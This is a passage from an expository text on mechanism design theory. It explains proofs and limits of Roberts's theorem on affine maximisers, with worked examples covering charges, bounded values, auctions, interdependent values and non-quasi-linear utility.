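The two theorems differ in the same way as the results about orderings. Without payments, only a person's ranking of the alternatives affects which report is best, so any increasing transformation of their row leaves the best report unchanged. This invariance led to Arrow's dictator. With payments, the sizes of the gaps between utilities also matter, because people weigh them against money. Adding a constant to the whole row still leaves the best report unchanged, which corresponds to the translation invariance that led to weighted sums. Mishra and Sen point out that Arrow's theorem can be used to prove the Gibbard–Satterthwaite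 theorem, and the other way round.

The larger set of rules depends heavily on quasi-linear utility. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (Ma, Meir and Parkes, 2018) considers people for whom losing a unit of money reduces utility by either α or β, depending on the alternative. Money might matter slightly more to someone if the city builds the opera house than if it builds the school. If people can have any values and any combination of these two rates, the only truthful rules that use no lotteries and can pick every alternative are dictatorships in which one person chooses from a fixed price list. This holds whenever α and β differ, however slightly.

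### Why charges destroy the ordering

For neutral rules, we compared two vectors by checking which alternatives were in the choice set, the alternatives that f picks after any increase in their own column, however small. With a charge, the answer can depend on which alternative has which vector. Here a and b swap columns:

| | a | b | c | f picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First profile | (5, 2) | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | |
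| Score | 12 − 6 = 6 | 7 | 0 | b |
| Second profile | (3, 1) | (5, 2) | (0, 0) | |
| Score | 7 − 6 = 1 | 12 | 0 | b |

In the first profile, (3, 1) beats (5, 2), although both people are better off under (5, 2). In the second, (5, 2) beats (3, 1). When a and b have the same column, b beats a, so a vector need not tie with itself.

Binary independence still holds because its proof used only positive association. This property says that if f chooses an alternative, it still chooses it after each person's utility for that alternative rises by more than their utility for any other. Whether a beats b therefore depends only on their two utility vectors. Without neutrality, however, we can't carry this comparison over to other pairs of alternatives. The same problem arises for a functional that ranks alternatives by a weighted sum of utilities minus a constant specific to each alternative. It satisfies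 binary independence but violates Pareto indifference, so no ordering of utility vectors can reproduce its ranking.

### Shifting the charges away

Mishra and Sen turn f into a neutral rule, apply the theorem for neutral rules, and then undo the change. They start from the profile in which everyone values every alternative at zero.

1. **Find the required rises.** Some alternatives are already in the choice set at the all-zero profile, and their required rise is zero. For any other alternative, raise everyone's value for it by the same amount, keeping all other values at zero. It must eventually enter the choice set. By non-imposition, f picks this alternative at some profile. If we go from there to a profile in which its column is high enough and the others are zero, it gains more than the others for everyone, so f still picks it. Let r(x) be the smallest rise at which x enters.

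In the example, b and c are in the choice set from the start. If a has the column (s, s), its score is 3s − 6, so it enters the choice set when s = 2.

2. **Check that a new alternative joins the others.** Suppose x were alone in the choice set when it entered. The others would be strictly outside, so we could raise all their columns slightly without letting any of them in. Lowering x's column slightly has the same effect, so x would still be in the choice set after a smaller rise. This contradicts the definition of r(x). By binary independence, the alternatives that were in the choice set from the start either all stay or all leave, so they all stay.

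3. **Apply all the rises together.** Let every alternative x have the column (r(x), …, r(x)), and let z be one of the alternatives with a required rise of zero. Each x has the same column as it had when it joined z in the choice set, and z's column is still zero. By binary independence, x and z are now either both in the choice set or both outside it. This holds for every x, and the choice set is never empty, so it contains every alternative. In the example, the columns are (2, 2), (0, 0) and (0, 0), and all three scores are zero.

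4. **Define a shifted rule.** Let g be the rule that adds r(x) to everyone's reported value for each x and then applies f. In the example, g adds 2 to both people's values for a.

5. **Show that g is implementable.** Pay each person what f would pay at the shifted profile, plus r(x) if g picks x. A person who values x at 5 then gets the same total under g as a person who values it at 5 + r(x) would get under f. This is true of every report they could make, so honesty is best under g because it is best under f.

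6. **Show that g is neutral.** For any two alternatives x and y, let P(x, y) contain every difference between x's column and y's column that occurs in some profile where x is in the choice set. If these sets are the same for all pairs, the rule is neutral. This is because x is in the choice set exactly when its column minus y's column belongs to P(x, y) for every other alternative y, and if all the sets are equal, this test does not depend on the alternatives' names.

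If β is in P(x, y) and α is in P(y, z), then β + α is in P(x, z). To see this, we can give z the column 0, y the column α and x the column β + α, and make any other alternatives bad enough to stay outside the choice set. If z is in the choice set, so is y, and if y is, so is x. The choice set is not empty, so it contains x.

By step 3, g's choice set at the all-zero profile contains every alternative, so zero is in all of g's difference sets. If β is in P(x, y), adding zero from P(y, w) puts β in P(x, w), and adding zero from P(z, x) puts it in P(z, w). The sets for all pairs are therefore equal.

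7. **Apply the neutral theorem and shift back.** There are weights λ such that g always picks an alternative with the highest weighted sum. To recover f, we subtract the rises from the reported values and apply g. So f maximises the weighted sum of tᵢ(x) − r(x), which equals the weighted sum of the original values minus r(x) times the total weight.

The charge is therefore the required rise multiplied by the total weight, which is 2 × 3 = 6 in the example. At the first profile in the earlier table of swapped columns, subtracting 2 from both entries of a's column turns (5, 2) into (3, 0). The weighted sum is then 6, which is less than b's 7, as before.

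The next table shows how the shift changes the difference sets in the example. The first alternative's column minus the second's is (d₁, d₂):

| Pair | Difference set for f | Difference set for g |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | 2d₁ + d₂ ≥ 6 | 2d₁ + d₂ ≥ 0 |
| b, a | 2d₁ + d₂ ≥ −6 | 2d₁ + d₂ ≥ 0 |
| b, c | 2d₁ + d₂ ≥ 0 | 2d₁ + d₂ ≥ 0 |

The rises in value could differ between people, though equal rises are convenient. In the example, raising only person 1's value for a by 3 would also offset the charge, since 2 × 3 = 6. But we do not know the weights in advance, and if person 1's weight were zero, raising only their value would have no effect. Raising everyone's value always works because at least one person has positive weight.

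Adding or subtracting the rises could push values outside a bounded range, so this proof requires all valuations to be possible, whereas the neutral theorem does not.

### Proofs that study differences directly

Roberts's own proof also used difference sets, though he defined them by the alternative that f actually picks, not by the choice set. Mishra and Sen's sets include the whole boundary, as the "≥" signs in the table show. (Their paper describes their sets as the interiors of Roberts's, but they are the closures.)

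In *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem* (2009), Dobzinski and Nisan described Roberts's proof as somewhat "magical" and replaced it with a modular one. They hoped the new proof would help extend the theorem to combinatorial auctions and scheduling, where not every valuation is possible.

Lavi, Mu'Alem and Nisan (2009), in *Two simplified proofs for Roberts' theorem*, give one proof that keeps Roberts's central idea but greatly simplifies the construction around it. Carbajal and colleagues model their own proof on the work of Lavi and colleagues. It has no ordering of vectors and finds the charges before the weights:

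1. For each pair x and y, take the differences between their columns at profiles where f picks x. Let Q(x, y) contain every vector that is higher for everyone than one of these differences. In the example, Q(a, b) is the set where 2d₁ + d₂ > 6.
2. By positive association, a vector cannot be in Q(x, y) while its negative is in Q(y, x). Between them, Q(x, y) and the negatives of Q(y, x) cover the whole space except for a boundary.
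3. Move along the diagonal, through the vectors (s, …, s), and record the value of s beyond which they belong to Q(x, y). In the example, this is 2 for a and b, −2 for b and a, and 0 for b and c. The values are consistent, since the one for x and y plus the one for y and z equals the one for x and z. This means that they are differences between numbers attached to the single alternatives, here 2 for a and 0 for b and c. These numbers are the required rises.
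4. Shift each set along the diagonal so that its entry point becomes the origin. All the sets then coincide.
5. The common set is open, and it contains the sum of any two of its members and half of any member, so it is convex. By the separating hyperplane theorem, there are weights λ with λ·d > 0 for every d in the set. The set turns out to contain every vector for which this holds.

In the example, the common set is the half-plane where 2d₁ + d₂ > 0. For the shifted rule g, this is the set of vectors that the induced ordering ranks above the origin. Mishra and Sen also need a hyperplane, but they use it in their proof of the neutral theorem. There it touches the set of vectors at least as good as a given one, which is almost the same as the common set.

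The second proof by Lavi and colleagues instead builds on monotonicity conditions such as one that Jean-Charles Rochet identified in 1987, now called cycle monotonicity. Weak monotonicity compares two reports by the same person, while Rochet's condition applies to a cycle of any number of reports. This condition characterises implementable rules on any domain but does not provide a formula for them. To derive the weighted sums and charges, Lavi and colleagues also assume "player decisiveness", so this proof establishes a weaker theorem.

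The ordering approach makes some steps of the other proofs easier to understand. One is the lemma that differences in P(x, y) and P(y, z) add up to a difference in P(x, z). For a neutral rule, this follows from transitivity and translation invariance. If x's vector is at least as good as y's, and y's is at least as good as z's, then x's is at least as good as z's, and translation invariance lets us measure each comparison from the origin. The approach also separates the weights from the charges. The weights come from a theorem about orderings that social choice theorists had known for decades, and only the charges need a new argument.

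Proofs that work with differences don't depend on the levels of people's values. If someone's value for every alternative rises by 10, the differences between columns stay the same. Ma, Meir and Parkes use this when they replace values with willingness to pay, measured from each person's least preferred alternative. Every row must then contain a zero, so no profile can give all the alternatives the column (2, 2). The construction of the ordering requires such profiles, but the proof by Lavi and colleagues requires only that the differences vary freely, so it still works with small changes.

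Differences also help when there are infinitely many alternatives. Suppose a city can provide any amount of a public good between 0 and 1, and people's values vary continuously with the amount. To show that the induced ordering is complete, Mishra and Sen use a profile in which every column is either u or v. No such profile exists here, because a continuous function cannot change from u to v without taking other values in between. Carbajal and colleagues prove that an implementable rule must still be an affine maximiser in this setting if it can pick at least three alternatives.

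### Searching for mechanisms

Designers often want something other than the highest total value, such as more revenue, and charges can help. In the first example, the charge of 6 raised the two people's combined payments from 0.5 to 5.5 without changing the choice. Affine maximisers with the standard payments stay truthful for any positive weights and any charges, so a computer can adjust these numbers without checking every possible lie. With n people and m alternatives, only n + m − 2 of these numbers are independent, because multiplying all the weights and charges by the same positive number changes nothing, and neither does adding the same number to every charge.

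Curry, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings*, apply this method to sequences of decisions, such as selling items one after another or scheduling tasks. Their program tunes the weights and the "boosts" (charges with the sign reversed), and finds truthful mechanisms that do better than the standard Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism on goals such as revenue. They justify searching only affine maximisers partly by the difficulty of the full problem and partly by Roberts's theorem. But the theorem applies only when people may value the alternatives in any way. In many auctions, bidders care only about what they receive, so searching only affine maximisers may miss better truthful mechanisms.

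## Where the reduction to an ordering breaks down

To prove the theorems about truthful rules, we had to construct profiles by exchanging two columns, filling a profile with copies of two vectors, or raising one alternative's column for everyone. If a problem doesn't allow one of these constructions, there are often truthful rules that don't maximise a weighted sum, even one adjusted by fixed charges.

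### Two alternatives

With only two alternatives, the induced ordering can fail to be transitive. Our proof of transitivity uses a profile with three different columns, but a profile over two alternatives has only two columns.

Marchant and Mishra (2015), in *Mechanism design with two alternatives in quasi-linear environments*, give an example with two people. Let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which persons 1 and 2 value a above b. The rule picks a if d₁³ + d₂ ≥ 0, and b otherwise. It can be implemented by charging each person their threshold when it picks a, as can the earlier rule that adds the cubes of people's gains.

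The rule is also neutral, and the relation it induces between utility vectors is complete and continuous and satisfies weak Pareto and translation invariance. But the relation has a cycle:

| First vector | Second vector | d₁³ + d₂ | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 4) | (−1, 2) | −1 + 2 = 1 | first |
| (−1, 2) | (0, 0) | −1 + 2 = 1 | first |
| (−2, 4) | (0, 0) | −8 + 4 = −4 | second |

The proof for weighted sums therefore fails at its second step, which uses transitivity to show that the sum of two vectors at least as good as the origin is also at least as good. Here (−1, 2) is better than the origin, but its sum with itself, (−2, 4), is worse. The set of vectors at least as good as the origin isn't convex, so we can't use a hyperplane to find weights.

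Marchant and Mishra recover weighted sums by assuming transitivity directly. Suppose each person's values for both alternatives lie in the same open interval. An implementable rule must then maximise a weighted sum if it satisfies two conditions:

- **Unanimity.** If everyone prefers one alternative, the rule picks it.
- **Transitivity.** If a is the only alternative in the choice set when a and b have the columns u and v, and also when they have v and w, then the rule picks a when they have u and w. The same holds for b.

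A designer may have little reason to insist on transitivity here, because a cycle among three vectors never appears in a choice between two alternatives. Marchant and Mishra also offer a condition called independence. Take two profiles in which the rule picks a, and exchange b's columns between them. Independence requires that the rule still pick a in at least one of the new profiles after any increase in a's column, however small. The cube rule violates this:

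| Profile | Column of a | Column of b | d₁³ + d₂ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, −3) | (−1, 3) | 8 − 6 = 2 | a |
| Second | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | a |
| First, with b's column from the second | (1, −3) | (0, 0) | 1 − 3 = −2 | b |
| Second, with b's column from the first | (0, 0) | (−1, 3) | 1 − 3 = −2 | b |

An affine maximiser cannot do this, because the exchange changes a's lead over b in each profile but leaves the sum of the two leads unchanged, so they can't both become negative. Marchant and Mishra prove that if values have no upper limit, an implementable rule that satisfies independence must be an affine maximiser.

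The proof shifts the charges away, as Mishra and Sen do, so that a and b tie when their columns are equal. Suppose a strictly beats b when a's column is u and b's is v, and again when a's is v and b's is w. Exchanging b's columns gives u against w and v against v. If we first lower a's columns slightly, a still wins both original comparisons but loses the one where both columns were v. By independence, a must then win with u against w, which gives transitivity.

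Without independence, we can still describe many implementable rules by their thresholds. Suppose that under a rule, each person can bring about either alternative whatever the others report, and the possible values of dᵢ form an interval. The rule is then implementable if and only if it maximises a sum of "generalized" utilities, which may depend on everyone's reports. Person i's generalized utility can be dᵢ minus their threshold for a, and zero for b. In the cube rule, the generalized utilities for a are d₁ + ∛d₂ for person 1 and d₂ + d₁³ for person 2, which always have the same sign.

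This class is much larger than the class of affine maximisers, and the designer has to choose a function for each person, not just a weight. It also leaves out some implementable rules, such as majority voting among three people, in which one person can't overrule two who agree.

Conditions on payments and participation can narrow the class too. *Binary public decisions with a status quo* (Athanasiou and Valletta, 2023) studies truthful mechanisms with voluntary participation. The undominated feasible mechanisms of this kind still form an infinite family, but n parameters are enough to describe it.

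### Bounded values and unequal treatment

If values are bounded, the neutral theorem still holds but Roberts's theorem can fail. Mishra and Sen show this with an example that they trace to Moldovanu and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2002), in *Ex-post implementation with interdependent valuations*. Two people value each of three alternatives at some number strictly between 0 and 1. We can state the rule as follows:

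- If person 1 values c at least 0.5 above b, pick c.
- Otherwise, pick the alternative with the highest total value, after subtracting a charge of 1.5 from a's total.

Here is a profile in which the first part applies:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Person 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Total minus charge | −0.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Person 1 values c 0.6 more than b, and person 2 values c 0.7 less than b. The rule picks c, although b has the higher total utility.

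Person 2 cannot gain by lying, because the rule picks c whatever they report. For person 1, we start from the standard payments, which equal person 2's value for the chosen alternative minus any charge. We then cap the payment for b at 0.5 more than the payment for c. (The payments in Mishra and Sen's paper are 1.5 higher for every alternative, which doesn't affect incentives.)

| Choice | Payment to person 1 | Person 1's total |
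|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 | −0.5 |
| b | 0.7 instead of 0.9 | 0.9 |
| c | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Person 1 does best with c, so they have no reason to lie. Without the cap, b would give person 1 a total of 1.1, and they would understate the value of c to get b. With the cap, person 1 prefers c to b exactly when c is worth at least 0.5 more to them, which matches the rule. If person 2 values b at most 0.5 above c, the cap has no effect and the standard payments work. The standard payments also work for person 2 whenever person 1's gap is below 0.5.

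Alternative a doesn't change this. Its total value is less than 2, so its score after the charge is less than 0.5. It can therefore win only if b and c each have a total below 0.5, and then neither person's gap between b and c can reach 0.5.

The rule is not an affine maximiser. When the gaps between b and c are small, it weights the two people equally and favours neither alternative. An affine maximiser that made the same choices in those cases would need equal weights for the two people and equal additive constants for b and c, so it would pick b in the example.

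The proof of Roberts's theorem fails when we try to shift the charge away. To offset a charge of 1.5, we add 0.75 to both people's reported values for a. The results must stay between 0 and 1, so under the shifted rule people can report only values between −0.75 and 0.25 for a, while their values for b and c can range from 0 to 1. Exchanging the columns of a and b may therefore produce an impossible profile. The three alternatives share only the values between 0 and 0.25. The neutral theorem applies there and gives equal weights, but it does not cover gaps as large as 0.6.

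The example needs two people because, as Mishra and Sen note, Roberts's theorem holds on any bounded domain when there is only one. A truthful rule then offers that person a fixed list of prices, which serve as the charges.

### Auctions

Suppose we are selling two items to two buyers, and each buyer cares only about what they receive:

| Alternative | Buyer 1's value | Buyer 2's value |
|---|---|---|
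| Buyer 1 gets both | any non-negative number | 0 |
| Buyer 2 gets both | 0 | any non-negative number |
| Buyer 1 gets the first item and buyer 2 the second | any non-negative number | any non-negative number |
| Buyer 1 gets the second item and buyer 2 the first | any non-negative number | any non-negative number |

When buyer 1 gets both items, buyer 2's value is always zero, so the possible utility vectors all lie on the horizontal axis. This set is neither full-dimensional nor open in the plane. Values for different alternatives may also constrain each other. For example, if an extra item is never a disadvantage, each buyer must value both items together at least as much as either one alone.

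Several steps of the reduction therefore fail. We can't exchange the first two columns, because that would require each buyer to care about what the other receives. We can't fill a profile with copies of one vector that is positive for both buyers. And we can't define choice sets as before, because that requires raising an alternative's column for everyone. Mishra and Sen add that neutrality is far too restrictive for auctions anyway.

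With three buyers and one item, even positive association of differences never applies. It applies only when every buyer's value for the chosen alternative rises by more than their value for any other alternative. But buyer 3 gets nothing whether buyer 1 or buyer 2 wins, so buyer 3's value for one of these outcomes cannot rise by more than their value for the other. The same problem arises for every outcome.

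This allows some strange rules. Suppose we never sell to buyer 3, but give the item to buyer 1 if buyer 3 bids more than 10, and to buyer 2 otherwise. Buyer 3 doesn't care who wins, and the other two can't affect the outcome, so nobody gains by lying. If buyer 3 could care who wins, the rule would need suitable payments to be truthful.

A more natural rule squares buyer 1's value, leaves the values of buyers 2 and 3 unchanged, and sells to the buyer with the highest resulting number. If the values are 3, 5 and 4, the numbers are 9, 5 and 4, so buyer 1 wins. Buyer 1 pays √5, about 2.24, the lowest value at which they would still have won. If every winner is charged in this way, buyers do best by reporting their true values. But the rule is not an affine maximiser. As buyer 1's value rises from 1 to 2 to 3, the value buyer 2 needs to beat buyer 1 rises from 1 to 4 to 9. Under an affine maximiser,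 equal steps in buyer 1's value would raise it by equal amounts.

Lavi, Mu'alem and Nisan, in *Towards a characterization of truthful combinatorial auctions* (2003), studied auctions in which bidders may value combinations of items. They showed that truthful rules that also satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives must be "almost affine maximizers". In Mishra and Sen's setting, the corresponding independence property followed from the incentives, but in an auction we may have to assume it. Marchant and Mishra cite later work by Dobzinski and Nisan, who found that, with two bidders, some truthful rules outside the affine family come close to maximising total value.

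Another way to recover a formula is to assume that rules are non-bossy, meaning that nobody can change what others receive without changing what they receive themselves. This excludes the rule in which buyer 3 chooses the winner. In *Non-bossy single object auctions* (2014), Debasis Mishra and Abdul Quadir show that, under a mild continuity condition, a non-bossy truthful rule for one item applies an increasing function to each buyer's value and sells to the buyer with the highest result, or to nobody if all the results are too low. The rule that squares buyer 1's value belongs to this class. We can still rank the bids, but the ranking compares individual buyers' values rather than vectors of everyone's utility.

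Swaprava Nath and Arunava Sen recover the full affine-maximiser result in *Affine maximizers in domains with selfish valuations* (2015). They also assume a form of non-bossiness, but they require the set of possible allocations to be rich and valuations to vary continuously with what a person receives. The richer set of allocations partly makes up for the freedom that valuations lose by being selfish.

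Some restrictions on valuations create no new rules. Marchant and Mishra report that Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky's result for continuous valuations extends to piecewise linear and smooth ones. A smooth curve can pass through any values at a few points, so the differences between a few alternatives can still vary freely, unlike in an auction.

### Values that depend on other people's information

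So far, each person has known their own values. But when companies bid for drilling rights, one company's survey may reveal how much oil another could extract. Each person then has a private signal, and their value for an alternative may depend on everyone's signals. If one person lies, the mechanism may miscalculate another person's values, so honesty may no longer be best when others lie. Economists therefore use ex-post implementation, which requires honesty to be best for each person whatever the others' signals are, provided the others report truthfully.

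When a change in one person's signal can also change other people's values, we can no longer change one person's row at a time. *The Limits of ex post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) proves that in this setting, if signals have several components and the value functions are generic, meaning that they have no special structure, the only implementable rules without lotteries are those that choose the same outcome whatever the signals are.

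A rule switches between two alternatives at a boundary in the space of signals. At this boundary, each person must be indifferent between the alternatives after payments, since otherwise someone just on one side of it would misreport. Each person's payment for a given alternative can depend only on other people's reports. With multidimensional signals, such payments usually can't make everyone indifferent along the same boundary.

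Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Moldovanu (2008), in *Ex-post implementation and preference aggregation via potentials*, recover affine maximisers when values are separable, meaning that each person's value for an alternative is the sum of an own part, which depends only on their own signal, and a remainder, which depends only on other people's signals. A payment can cancel the remainder, which leaves an ordinary problem in which people know their own values. If there are at least three alternatives and the own parts can take any values, every implementable rule that can pick each alternative must maximise a weighted sum of the own parts minus fixed charges. They note that this result, like Roberts's theorem, fails with two alternatives or bounded own parts.

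The weights now have a different role. Suppose person 2's value is just their own part, while person 1's value is their own part plus twice person 2's:

| | Person 1's own part | Person 2's own part | Person 1's value | Person 2's value | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| y | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Maximising total value means giving person 2's own part three times the weight of person 1's, because person 2's signal affects both people. Equal weights would pick x. But if the remainders aren't proportional to the own parts, there may be no affine maximiser that reproduces the efficient choice. Moldovanu and Meyer-ter-Vehn suggest that their characterisation can then simplify the search for the best implementable rule.

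Jehiel and colleagues also consider values that share a common term, which can depend on everyone's signals in a more complicated way. Each person's value is the sum of this term and a remainder that payments can cancel, multiplied by a positive number specific to that person. If signals have several components and the common term is generic, every non-constant implementable rule maximises the common term plus a fixed amount for each alternative. The designer can still choose these amounts, but not the weights.

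The conclusion changes again if each signal is a single number. Suppose two people each have a value between 0 and 1 for building a bridge and zero for not building it. Any rule is implementable if raising a person's value never changes its choice from building to not building, even if the boundary between the values where it builds and those where it doesn't is curved.

### When money matters differently

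The derivation of weak monotonicity relied on payments cancelling out. They may not cancel for someone who is short of cash or averse to risk, because the same payment can matter more under one alternative than another. Ma, Meir and Parkes show that even a small difference of this kind can leave only dictatorships.

*Mechanism Design without Quasilinearity* (Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa, 2016) uses a more general model, in which people prefer more money to less and their preferences vary continuously with payments. A monotonicity property still characterises the truthful mechanisms, but, like weak monotonicity, it doesn't give us weights.

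*Almost Quasi-linear Utilities in Disguise* (Nehama, 2019) keeps the formula by weakening quasi-linearity only where it matters least. Nehama assumes that a quasi-linear utility function correctly predicts a person's preference between two options if at least one has non-negative utility, but may be wrong if both have negative utility. In one example, when utility is above zero, paying one more unit of money lowers it by one unit, whatever the alternative. Below zero, the same payment lowers utility by a third of a unit if the alternative is a, one unit if it is b and three units if it is c.

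Suppose the payments ensure that anyone who reports honestly ends up with at least zero. Any comparison between honesty and a lie then includes an option above the threshold, so the quasi-linear formula ranks the two correctly. Nehama extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms to these preferences and proves that, if people may value the alternatives in any way, the extended mechanisms are essentially the only truthful ones that can pick every alternative.

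Nehama also argues that it doesn't matter whether money has the same value for everyone or can pass from one person to another. The designer could charge one person in dollars and another in hours of work. Each person only has to compare their own value for an alternative with their own payment, and the weights convert between the scales. Equal weights would have no special meaning, since measuring one person's work in minutes instead of hours would make them unequal.

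### Checking a new problem

For a ranking problem, we can begin by checking Pareto indifference, binary independence and whether any three utility vectors can appear in the same table. If Pareto indifference fails, the weak welfarism theorem may still help. A choice problem raises more questions:

| Question | Why it matters | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Can the rule pick at least three alternatives? | Transitivity needs a third column | Check independence, or describe the rule by its thresholds |
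| Do people know their own values? | We change one row at a time | See whether payments can cancel the effect of other people's signals |
| Is utility quasi-linear? | Payments must cancel out | See whether it is quasi-linear for everyone who reports honestly |
| Can we exchange any two columns, and raise one slightly for everyone? | We need this to define and compare choice sets | Study differences between columns; in auctions, try non-bossiness |
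| Can a profile consist of copies of any two or three vectors? | The ordering must be complete and transitive | See whether the differences between a few alternatives vary freely |
| Is the rule neutral? | One ordering must work for every pair of alternatives | Shift the charges away if values are unbounded |
| Do the possible vectors form an open convex set? | The hyperplane argument needs room in every direction | If values start at zero and the rule is anonymous, use Milnor's argument |

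Suppose a city must choose one of three sites for a waste incinerator and can pay or charge residents. If residents can value each site at any amount strictly between −$1,000 and $0, and the city has no preference between the sites, the reduction works. If one site costs more to build on, the rule may not be neutral, and because values are bounded we can't be sure that it is an affine maximiser. Now suppose the city knows how far each resident lives from each site, and a resident's loss is that distance in kilometres multiplied by a private cost per kilometre. Each resident then has only one number to report. For someone who lives 1, 2 and 4 kilometres from the three sites, the losses are always in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. Exchanging two columns would break this ratio, so the reduction fails even if the city treats all the sites alike.
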